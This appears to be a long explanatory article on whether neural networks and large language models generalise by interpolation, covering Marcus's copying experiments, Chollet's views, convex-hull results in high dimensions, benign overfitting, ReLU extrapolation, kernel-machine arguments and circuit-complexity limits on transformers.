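# Neural networks as interpolators: what large language models do well and where they fail on exact multi-step reasoning

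## What interpolation and exact reasoning mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are learned from examples. A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Many researchers think neural networks handle new cases by interpolation, which means blending or filling in between cases from their training. This would explain why language models write fluently on almost any subject but make mistakes in long calculations.

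Language models make these slips despite some remarkable successes. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked code, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nine months earlier, *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026), described a test in which leading models from 2024 and 2025 added pairs of equally long numbers, with a hundred pairs at each length from one digit to a hundred. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs. Most models were already making errors at twenty digits.

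The comparison is a little unfair because the addition test asked older models for just the answer, while Alpöge and Claude worked with written intermediate steps and a proof checker. Still, the pencil-and-paper addition method that children learn works for numbers of any length, and the models' training text contains many descriptions of it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. GPT-5 reads a long number in groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, each layer computes a new vector for each position in the text by blending vectors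 from other positions, with more weight on those that match that position best, and then transforms the result further. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the software adds to the text before running the network again.

During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a body of text the size of the web. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model. Whatever the network can do with sums comes from adjusting its weights to text that contains sums, not from a rule for addition that someone programmed.

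Each forward pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. A model can do more work on a problem only by producing more tokens. In 2022 researchers found that models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which the models can read back as they continue. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, do this without prompting, usually after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), several researchers caution that the written steps may not faithfully record the computation that produces the answer.

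### Three meanings of interpolation

Interpolation means estimating values between known points, and extrapolation means estimating values beyond them. For example, straight lines joining the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) give a value of 6.5 at x = 2.5. If the underlying rule is squaring, the true value is 6.25, so the estimate is close. Extending the last line to x = 10 gives 44, but the true value is 100. A parabola through the same three points gives exactly 100. Successful extrapolation depends on whether the fitted curve has the form of the underlying rule, which can't be determined from the three points alone.

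With more than one coordinate, "between" needs a definition. One candidate is the convex hull, the smallest region with no dents that contains all the training points. In a plane it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. A new case x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training cases:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ, with no negative weights and all weights adding up to 1.

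A photograph's coordinates might be the brightness of each pixel. When cases have hundreds of coordinates, new cases almost never fall inside the hull, so a network that classifies new photographs correctly is rarely interpolating in this sense.

A different sense of interpolation uses a latent space, the smaller set of coordinates in which a network's internal activity can be described. For photographs of a cup on a turntable, the cup's angle is a latent coordinate. Averaging the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure, but averaging their angles gives the view in between. In the 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, illustrates the idea with word vectors from 2013, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Chollet argues that transformers build spaces of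 this kind, in which a point halfway between two others has a meaning in between. This reading of "networks interpolate" is more plausible but harder to test. The latent space has to be specified before looking at the results, because anyone who picks the coordinates afterwards can describe almost any success as interpolation.

Statisticians also call a model with zero training error an interpolating fit. This definition covers only the training cases, so a network can memorise its training set perfectly and then predict well or badly on other inputs. For example, the straight lines and the parabola above both pass through all three points but differ by 56 at x = 10.

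### Exact multi-step tasks

In an exact multi-step task, each step has one right result, and one uncorrected mistake makes the final answer wrong. For example, when we add 478 and 356 on paper, the units give 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The hundreds give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834. If we forget the first carry, we get the wrong answer, 824, which still looks reasonable and has two of its three digits correct.

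The example also shows why the choice of space matters. 478 + 521 is 999, and 478 + 522 is 1000. These answers are neighbours on the number line, and because addition is linear, interpolating between known sums gives the exact answer. As digit strings, 999 and 1000 have no digits in common and differ in length. Language models work with digit strings and normally write the leftmost digits first, even though those digits may depend on a carry that starts at the far right.

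Long tasks are hard even for a system that follows the right method. Let p be the step accuracy, the probability of carrying out a single step correctly. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. Multiplying two 14-digit numbers on paper takes 14 × 14 = 196 single-digit products before any addition. At a step accuracy of 0.99, the chance of getting all 196 right is 0.99¹⁹⁶, or about 14%. At 0.999, it is about 82%.

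Bie and colleagues credit this model of language-model errors to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. It assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that none are corrected. If a system misaligns the columns in 1% of problems, gets every step wrong in those, and never errs otherwise, its average step accuracy is still 0.99, but it answers 99% of problems correctly. If a system instead rereads its work and fixes nine errors out of ten, its effective step accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and the share of problems it answers correctly rises from 14% to 82%. A model that answers at once has little chance to correct itself, but a reasoning model can go back over its chain of thought, so the formula may badly underestimate its accuracy.

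### The claim that networks only interpolate

Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, gave an early precise version of the claim in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He described each input to a network as a list of features and defined the "training space" as every input made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training. Informally, correct answers inside this space are interpolations, and correct answers outside it are extrapolations. The training space differs from the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs. For example, if the training inputs are 101 and 011, then 111 is in the training space because each of its digits occurred in the same position in training, but no weighted average of the two inputs produces it.

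Marcus trained small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 patterns mastered the task. Another, trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, failed on odd ones. Given a string of ones, it returned ones with a zero at the end. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, or the learning rate, made no difference. When Marcus informally asked adults about a shorter version, they consistently inferred that the rule was to copy.

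The training rule explains the failure. It changes the weight from a unit with activity a to output unit j by

Δw = η · a · (tⱼ − oⱼ) · oⱼ(1 − oⱼ),

where η is the learning rate, tⱼ the target for that output and oⱼ the output the network actually gave. In the even-number training the last input is always 0, so a = 0 and the weights leading out of it never change. The formula for output j also contains no other output's target. Nine columns of successful copying therefore carry no information to the tenth output, whose only lesson is that its target is always 0.

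This argument is about what networks learn in training. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, rejects the simpler claim that such networks cannot represent rules. With suitable weights they can copy any number, but ordinary training may not find those weights. The 1998 derivation also does not carry over directly to today's models. It covers networks in which each column has separately trained weights, while a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text. A transformer could therefore apply what it learns about one digit to another, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

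Marcus has still kept to the conclusion. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a language model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right and did worse on longer ones. Marcus argued that the model was "generalizing by similarity" and had never learned the multiplication algorithm, but added that "some kind of hybrid may well work". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by the proof ("truly, genuinely amazing") but stressed that it involved months of expert human guidance.

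Chollet reached a similar view from geometry in *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the Keras Blog. Chollet described a network as a chain of smooth transformations that map one space onto another, and argued that such a mapping is reliable only near densely sampled training data. Chollet called this "local generalization" and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can handle situations they have never met. Chollet also predicted, wrongly, that no amount of training data would enable a network to turn a product description into working code.

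Chollet's 2023 essay describes a language model as "a continuous, interpolative kind of database" that stores programs as well as facts. The prompt "Rewrite this in the style of" retrieves one such program, and a slightly different wording retrieves a similar one. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* applies this idea to addition. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of additions becomes very accurate but never perfect, because it is "interpolating between the data points it has seen" and has not encoded the algorithm. According to the book, success depends on how familiar the problem is and not at all on its complexity.

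Chollet makes an exception for systems that adapt while they work on a problem. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, Chollet's own test of unfamiliar puzzles, he credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", in a statement preserved on programmer Simon Willison's weblog. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought. But in March 2026 he still called models "reliant on memorization and retrieval" in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*.

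### The view that networks can learn procedures

The opposing view is that training can produce general procedures that work on cases unlike any in the data. Jeff Elman, whose sentence-predicting network was one of Marcus's targets, gave an early reply in 1998. His *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* argued that "outside the training space" can mean two things. It can mean an input feature that was never active in training, in which case failure is unsurprising, since cats reared without seeing horizontal stripes also fail to develop neurons that respond to them. It can also mean a familiar word in an unfamiliar role, which networks can handle. Elman trained one on sentences in which "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 5,000 training trials, the network still gave "boy" a low probability of following "the girl talks to", but after 10,000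 it treated "boy" as an acceptable continuation.

The explanation is that "boy" shared other contexts with "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the network came to represent all of them in nearly the same way. The network therefore did more than repeat what it had seen, but it succeeded by placing "boy" among similar words, which is interpolation in a latent space and not evidence of a procedure. Marcus had already allowed for such cases, and considered the hard ones to be rules like copying, in which every new input requires a new output and no familiar category supplies the answer. Adding long numbers is hard in the same way, since most of the answers are numbers the model has never seen.

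Errors in arithmetic are better evidence for the opposing view. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found mistakes so regular, and so closely tied to how the model grouped digits, that they took them as "highly suggestive of some underlying algorithm" rather than of fuzzy matching to remembered problems. Regular errors show only that the model is running some definite process, which may be flawed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went much further, telling Quanta Magazine in a discussion of one of the company's mathematical proofs that "the model is reasoning like a human would". In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University offered "approximate retrieval" as a working hypothesis, in which the chain of thought makes the model more likely to produce text that resembles the reasoning in its training data.

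A transformer can hold an exact method for addition. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote one directly into the weights of two small language models. The altered models added correctly at every length tested, including lengths at which the agent had never run them. When the researchers instead trained the larger model on the same practice material, it lost accuracy as the numbers grew. This shows that training may not find a procedure even when the model can represent it. It does not show that training must fail, because the researchers did not use the best known training method for long numbers.

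### What each view predicts

Accuracy should fall on longer problems whether a system interpolates or follows the right method with occasional errors. A system that interpolates has fewer similar examples to draw on, because long sums are rarer in training data. A system that follows the right method has more steps in which to make an error, so it fails more often by the pⁿ rule. The shape of the decline is better evidence of which kind of system it is. If the system follows a method imperfectly, accuracy should decline smoothly, with no break at the longest problem in the training data. If it interpolates, accuracy should be good over the range the data cover and drop steeply beyond it, and a larger training set should move the drop without removing it.

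A cleaner test keeps the steps the same and changes only how familiar the problem is, for instance by altering the names and numbers in a well-known puzzle. Such changes should have little or no effect on the accuracy of a general procedure, while a system that works by similarity should become less accurate and sometimes give the answer to the well-known version. Inside the network, a general procedure for addition should appear as components that compute a carry for any pair of digits. Interpolation would more likely appear as a set of partial matches, each of which works for some range of numbers.

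Another test is to corrupt a step in a model's chain of thought. This should usually make the answer wrong if the model is working through a procedure in those steps, but should matter much less if the text mainly prompts retrieval. The two views can both be right about the same model, which may have learned an exact method for one task and rely on resemblance to training examples for another.

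## Mathematical results on interpolation in high dimensions

Whether a network interpolates can depend on the space considered. The sharpest disagreement is about the convex hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 coordinates, a new case almost never falls inside the hull of the training set. They concluded that extrapolation in this sense is normal and that hull membership poorly predicts how well a network will do, since image classifiers are accurate anyway.

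### New images and the convex hull

With a single coordinate, a new case is outside the hull only if it is smaller or larger than every training case. If the new case and 999 training cases come from the same source, the chance of that is 2 in 1,000. But a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If they varied independently, a new photograph would have a 0.998³⁰⁷² chance, or about 0.2%, of being within the training range on all of them. The hull is smaller than that range, because it also excludes unusual combinations of ordinary values. Real pixels resemble their neighbours, so this figure only illustrates how quickly the chance of falling outside the range grows with the number of coordinates.

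Balestriero and colleagues support their claim with a theorem about random points spread evenly through a ball, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). As they state it, a new point almost surely lies outside the hull of N others if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and inside the hull if N is above it. For d = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points. The first part of the statement is correct, but the second is not. At a threshold of roughly this size, at least one point in the whole collection becomes likely to lie inside the hull of the others. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) proved in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* that it takes about (d/2x)^(d/2) points for one particular new point to lie inside their hull with probability e^(−x). At d = 100, an even chance would take roughly 10⁹³ points.

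This correction makes the argument stronger for a ball, but the numbers depend heavily on the shape of the data. Bonnet and colleagues cite an older result showing that the hull of randomly chosen corners of a cube fills most of the cube once there are more than about 1.21^d corners, which is only 240 million at d = 100.

Photographs do not fill a ball or a cube, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and recorded 512 internal features for each image. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random and measured how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

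| Test images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

An untrained network with random weights gave 0%, 0% and 3% at 30 features, so the drop seems to come much more from the number of coordinates than from anything the network has learned.

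*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) had already reported that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull in pixel space. The CIFAR-10 test images also lie outside the hull when they are represented by the 64 features that a trained network computes just before its final classification. A follow-up, *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021), describes moving each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the hull, which reduced a classifier's accuracy from above 90% to 33%. The nearest point is a blend of training photographs, and most of the blends look vague even to people. A photograph outside the hull can therefore be easier to recognise than a blend on its edge, so pixel space is a poor place to look for the kind of interpolation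 Chollet has in mind.

### Closeness in a latent space

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had considered the hull in the wrong space. The experiments used small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 128 units in the last hidden layer. Once each classifier was trained, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a second network, to compress the 128 activities into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct them. The classifier's accuracy on the reconstructed activities was almost unchanged with only four to eight numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

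A two-neuron example shows how both findings can be right. Suppose the input varies only in a position z. Neuron A responds most strongly at z = 0, with activity e^(−z²), and neuron B at z = 1, with activity e^(−(z−1)²). The training cases z = 0 and z = 1 produce the activity pairs (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1). A new case at z = 0.5 is halfway between them in position and produces (0.78, 0.78), but the midpoint of the line segment joining the two training pairs is (0.68, 0.68). The hull of two points is the segment between them, so the new case is inside the hull if we measure position and outside it if we measure activity. This happens because the activities trace a curve as z changes, while the hull is straight. An autoencoder can straighten the curve and recover something like z.

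This also explains why Yousefzadeh reported "no trace" of a space in which the test images lie inside the hull. The 64 features are like the two neurons' activities, and the data may lie on a curved surface with far fewer than 64 dimensions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also concludes that most predictions are probably both close to interpolation on the curved surface where the data lie and extrapolation by the convex-hull definition.

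The share of images inside the hull is high partly because the space has few dimensions. In four dimensions, tens of thousands of points surround almost everything, and even with ten features, at least 90% of the test images in the table above are inside the hull.

With 16 latent dimensions, about half the test images lay inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example. Distance predicted whether the classifier would be right, while hull membership added little and did so unreliably. The main exception was a type of network that performed poorly on CIFAR-10, where some distance measures gave a different pattern.

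This is good evidence that these classifiers work by similarity, though unusual images may also be harder for any method. A stronger test would compare images that people find equally easy but that lie at different distances from the training set. Approximation is also often enough for classification, because most images near a picture of a seven are also sevens. Similar addition problems can have answers with no digits in common, so a method that classifies images well could still fail at addition.

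### Why a perfect fit can still predict well

A network with more weights than training examples can often fit every example exactly, including the random errors in the data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) cites substantial evidence that large networks with exact fits can still predict new cases well, although classical statistics suggests that they should do badly. This phenomenon is known as benign overfitting.

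A small model shows how this is possible. Suppose we have 99 noisy measurements of a quantity whose true value is 10, and their average happens to be exactly 10. The model has one shared weight w, which counts towards every prediction, and 99 private weights, each of which counts only for its own measurement. It fits measurement yᵢ exactly if w + vᵢ = yᵢ, and infinitely many choices of weights do this. Gradient descent, the standard training method of repeatedly changing the weights in the direction that reduces the error, settles on one of them. If all the weights start at zero, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which has

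w = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₉₉) / 100 = 9.9.

The private weights fit what is left, which is mostly noise. A new case uses none of these weights, so the model predicts 9.9, which is close to the truth even though the model has memorised every error in its training data.

A related effect, called double descent, depends on the number of weights. As researchers enlarge a model, its error on new cases often falls, rises to a peak when the model has just enough weights to fit the training set exactly, and then falls again. At the peak, typically only one exact fit exists, and it may be extreme. For example, a straight line has two weights, so only one line fits two measurements at different points. If the true value is 0 everywhere but the measurements at x = 1 and x = 1.1 are 0.1 and −0.1, that line has a slope of −2 and gives −17.9 at x = 10. A larger model has many exact fits, and training can settle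 on a much less extreme one.

Results on benign overfitting usually assume that new cases are drawn from the same distribution as the training cases. They can explain why a network that has memorised its training sums still does well on other sums of the same length, but they give no reason to expect it to do well on longer ones.

### ReLU networks outside their training range

Mathematicians can be more precise about what happens outside the range for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Three such units can imitate x² between 0 and 3:

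f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2).

This gives 0, 1, 4 and 9 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with straight lines in between. The slope changes only where a unit switches on. The last unit switches on at x = 2, and the slope is 5 from there on. So f(10) is 44, as with the joined-up lines in the earlier example, and f(100) is 494, when the true value is 10,000. Adding units that switch on within the range would make the function follow the curve more closely there, but the function would still be a straight line beyond it.

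A ReLU network has a finite number of units, so its output eventually becomes linear along any direction from the origin. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens in trained networks almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They proved that the slope along each direction approaches a constant, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof covers two-layer networks of infinite width trained with infinitesimal steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in outputs beyond the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

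The networks did much better with linear rules, but only if the training data extended in every direction. When one coordinate had the same value in all the training examples, the error outside the range was much larger. Similarly, Marcus's copying network was trained only on even numbers, so the last binary digit was 0 in every training example.

Xu and colleagues also found a way for neural networks to extrapolate some nonlinear rules. To find the shortest route through a network of roads, a program repeatedly adds the length of a road to the distance so far and keeps the smallest total. If the designer builds the "keep the smallest" step into the neural network, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Networks built this way worked on larger maps than those in training. But the designer has to know which step to build in, so the success depends partly on a person's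 understanding of the task.

These results are hard to apply directly to language models. A ReLU network could in principle learn to add quantities of any size, but a language model receives digits, and carrying is not linear in the digits. A longer number has the same kinds of token in more positions, rather than being a point further along a familiar direction. The theorem also does not cover some steps in transformers, such as the weighting of other positions.

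### Networks as kernel machines

The broadest mathematical argument for interpolation comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine stores its training examples and answers a new case x by a weighted sum of similarities:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + a_N K(x, x_N).

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Domingos argued that deep networks are approximately equivalent to kernel machines, a method that he said "simply memorizes the data". If so, many researchers are wrong to believe that deep networks discover new ways of representing data.

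The argument follows from the chain rule of calculus. Each training example pushes the weights in the direction that reduces the error on that example. This changes the answer to x as well, by an amount that depends on how far the same weights affect both answers. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the answer to x would change with each weight, so the overlap between two inputs is K_t(x, xₙ) = ∇f_t(x) · ∇f_t(xₙ) at time t in training. Adding up all the pushes, with half the squared error as the measure to reduce, gives

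f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K_t(x, xₙ) · (f_t(xₙ) − yₙ) dt.

The trained network's output for an input x is the untrained network's output plus a contribution from each training example, proportional to the example's similarity to x and to the network's error on that example during training.

Under this formula, a network can be right even far outside its training range if the kernel suits the rule it is learning. An example is the simplest model, f(x) = w·x, with w starting at 0 and a single training example, x = 1 and y = 2. The gradient is x itself, so the similarity between 10 and 1 is 10 × 1 = 10. The errors during training add up to −2, and the formula gives f(10) = 10 × 2 = 20. This is exactly right if the rule is 2x, but if the rule is 2x², the correct answer is 200.

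Training also shapes the kernel of a large network. Guo and colleagues note that inputs far apart in ordinary distance can be close in the space of gradients, and that this space changes considerably as practical networks learn. A learned kernel might treat two sums as similar because both need a carry in the same column, and discovering that similarity would amount to learning a representation. Changes in the kernel during training may also explain why, as *a blitz through classical statistical learning theory* (2021) describes, deep networks often improve with more computation on the same data, while kernel methods do not.

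Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, raise the more technical objection that Domingos has to let the coefficients depend on the new case x to put the result in the standard form, while an ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for all cases. They prefer the integral above, which describes each moment of training as an exact kernel machine but does not describe the finished network as one.

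The original theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps, which *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* identifies as a limitation. Guo and colleagues have since extended the formula to Adam and other common training methods that use random batches of data. Their extension applies to expected outputs, and its proof excludes ReLU units. They later added a correction for curvature in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026). These extensions make the formula more realistic, but the network still learns the kernel.

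Courtois and colleagues also tested what gradient descent finds in practice by training a network to fill in shapes from their outlines. A simple algorithm can do this by moving along each row of pixels and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every boundary mark. The network was almost 100% accurate on shapes like those in training, but on a more complicated shape its answer overlapped the correct area by only 51%.

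They then reduced the task to a single row of 128 positions and used a network whose structure closely matched the algorithm. After training on 10,000 rows with ten marks each, the network solved rows with twenty marks with an error of about 10⁻⁷. It had learned the exact method by gradient descent. But widening one of its filters was enough to prevent this, and a much larger network learned only an approximate method, whose error grew from about 10⁻⁴ at four marks to 10⁻³ at ten and 10⁻² at twenty.

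### What would count against interpolation

If we may choose the latent space after seeing the results, we can describe even the network that learned the exact method as an interpolator. For example, we can describe each position in the row by whether the number of marks so far is odd and whether that position has a mark. All four combinations occur in training, so in these coordinates a row of twenty marks contains nothing new, and the network has merely reused familiar cases. The same kind of description works for addition, where every column consists of two digits and a possible carry. If "interpolation" covers these cases, no success could count against the claim that networks interpolate, and that claim no longer conflicts with the view that they learn procedures.

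Once researchers have fixed the space and the measure of distance, the claim that networks interpolate fails if a network stays accurate far from its training data, or if distance has no effect on accuracy when difficulty is held constant. By this standard, Courtois and colleagues' small network is a counterexample for the number of marks, which they chose in advance. Bonnasse-Gahot's results on classifiers could also have contradicted the claim by showing that distance was irrelevant, but they supported interpolation.

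The network and its training determine the space of gradients, so nobody has to choose it. If a new case depends on weights that no training example affected, training has given the network no information about that part of the answer. Marcus's network failed on odd numbers for this reason. Guo and colleagues use a similar idea to detect extrapolation failures, but their experiments are simple. A complete calculation for a language model would need the gradients of every training text at every training step.

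Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and very small networks, and recent work on language models has focused on definitions. The essay *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies the convex-hull argument to chatbots, though Balestriero and colleagues tested only images and artificial data. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) instead compares token sequences, and counts a prompt as interpolation if its exact sequence occurred in training. For other prompts, the paper measures how much models that match on the training data could differ nearby.

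If extrapolation means handling any sequence that is absent from the training text, almost every long prompt requires it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of twenty tokens, and a training text of 10¹⁴ tokens can contain at most 10¹⁴ of them. Language models handle most new sentences easily, so whether a sequence is new predicts their failures no better than whether it lies in the convex hull of the training data. For arithmetic, the number of digits is a more useful measure, because researchers can fix the range used in training and test well beyond it.

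## Mathematical limits on what a transformer can compute

Some long problems may be impossible for a transformer to solve in one forward pass, whatever its weights or training data. Computer scientists have proved limits of this kind by comparing transformers with circuits. The limits affect tasks such as following a long series of moves, but not adding or multiplying two numbers.

### Circuits of fixed depth

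Every forward pass of a transformer goes through the same number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at once. A longer prompt therefore increases the number of parallel calculations but not the number of sequential steps. For this reason, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers with fixed-depth circuits rather than with machines that process a text one symbol at a time.

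A circuit here is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. With k = 3, for example, the input 110011 gives 1 because it contains four ones.

A problem belongs to the class TC0 if threshold circuits can solve it at every input length n, with the same depth for all n and a size that grows no faster than some power of n. The class NC1 limits each gate to two inputs but allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of levels. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates with depth proportional to log n can replace each threshold gate.

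Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a log-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. Log precision means that each internal value has a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is not far from the 16 or 32 bits used in real models. The proof replaces each part of the network with a threshold circuit of fixed depth. The attention step, for instance, multiplies short numbers and adds up n of the results, and such circuits can do both. Because the number of layers is also fixed, the whole circuit has fixed depth, as TC0 requires.

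Extra precision doesn't remove the limit. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision that "go far beyond what is practical". But low precision can make a model weaker than the theorem allows. Suppose an attention head averages 10,000 positions, where either 5,000 or 5,001 contain a 1 and the rest contain a 0. The two averages differ by 0.0001, but 16-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.0005 apart, so both averages round to 0.5.

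### Five cups and a long series of shuffles

Imagine five cups in a row, A B C D E. If we swap the first two and then move whichever cup is now first to the end, we get A C D E B. If we make the same moves in the opposite order, we get C B D E A. Because the order of the moves matters, we can't find the final arrangement just by counting how often each move occurs.

Following the shuffles one at a time takes n steps. We can instead combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds. The number of rounds grows as log n, so the problem is in NC1.

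David Barrington, a computer scientist, proved in the 1980s that tracking five shuffled cups is also among the hardest problems in NC1. His proof translates any NC1 circuit into a series of shuffles. To compute "x and y", we make shuffle a only if condition x holds and shuffle b only if condition y holds, then undo a (if we made it), and then undo b (if we made it). If either condition fails, everything cancels and the cups return to their starting order. If both hold, the cups end up in a different order, provided that doing a then b gives a different result from doing b then a. With five cups, we can choose a and b so that the combined result is the same type of shuffle as a and b, which lets us nest the construction as deeply as we like. With four cups or fewer, enough nesting always cancels out, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can track the shuffles.

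If TC0 and NC1 are different, no log-precision transformer can track shuffles of five cups in one pass at every length. The theorem does not specify a length at which a particular model must fail. If each round of combining shuffles in pairs took two layers, a 100-layer network could complete 50 rounds, enough for about 10¹⁵ shuffles. A large model that fails on a few hundred shuffles therefore probably fails for some other reason. Merrill and Sabharwal note that practical transformers may solve such problems when the input is short.

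### An unproved assumption

As of early December 2026, no one has published a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which has this question as its title. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

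Known methods are still far from separating TC0 from NC1, which would require showing that some NC1 problem needs more gates than any power of n at every fixed depth. For threshold circuits of depth three with weights of moderate size, the best general lower bound is only about n^(3/2) gates, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026). Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list as a "big open problem" whether TC0 fails to contain all of NEXP, an enormous class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

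At least one limit on a single pass needs no such assumption. The permanent of a square table is a sum of products, one for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent lies outside a strict version of TC0, in which one very simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* places transformers inside that version, so none can compute permanents of every size in one pass.

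### Addition and multiplication within TC0

A circuit can add two numbers with a depth that doesn't grow with the number of digits, even though a carry can travel the whole length of a number. It finds all the carries at once rather than one column at a time. A carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 4,657 + 2,345, the units add up to 12 and the tens and hundreds to 9 each, so a carry reaches the thousands and the answer, 7,002, begins with 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The circuit can check this condition for every pair of columns at the same time.

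Threshold gates can reduce multiplication to a single addition. Multiplying two 1,000-bit numbers means adding up 1,000 shifted rows. If we cut the columns into blocks ten bits wide, each row contributes at most 1,023 to a block, so the block's total is below 2²⁰ and fits into 20 bits, the width of two blocks. The totals of the odd-numbered blocks then fit side by side in one long number, and those of the even-numbered blocks in another. Threshold gates can compute all the block totals in parallel, and adding the two long numbers gives the product. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* also cites a paper on fixed-depth threshold circuits for division and for multiplying many numbers together.

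The circuit theorems therefore do not rule out a transformer adding or multiplying two long numbers in one pass, so the failure of small transformers to learn multiplication needs another explanation. However, Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that unless TC0 equals NC1, a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot directly evaluate every long formula with many nested brackets, even when the numbers are small.

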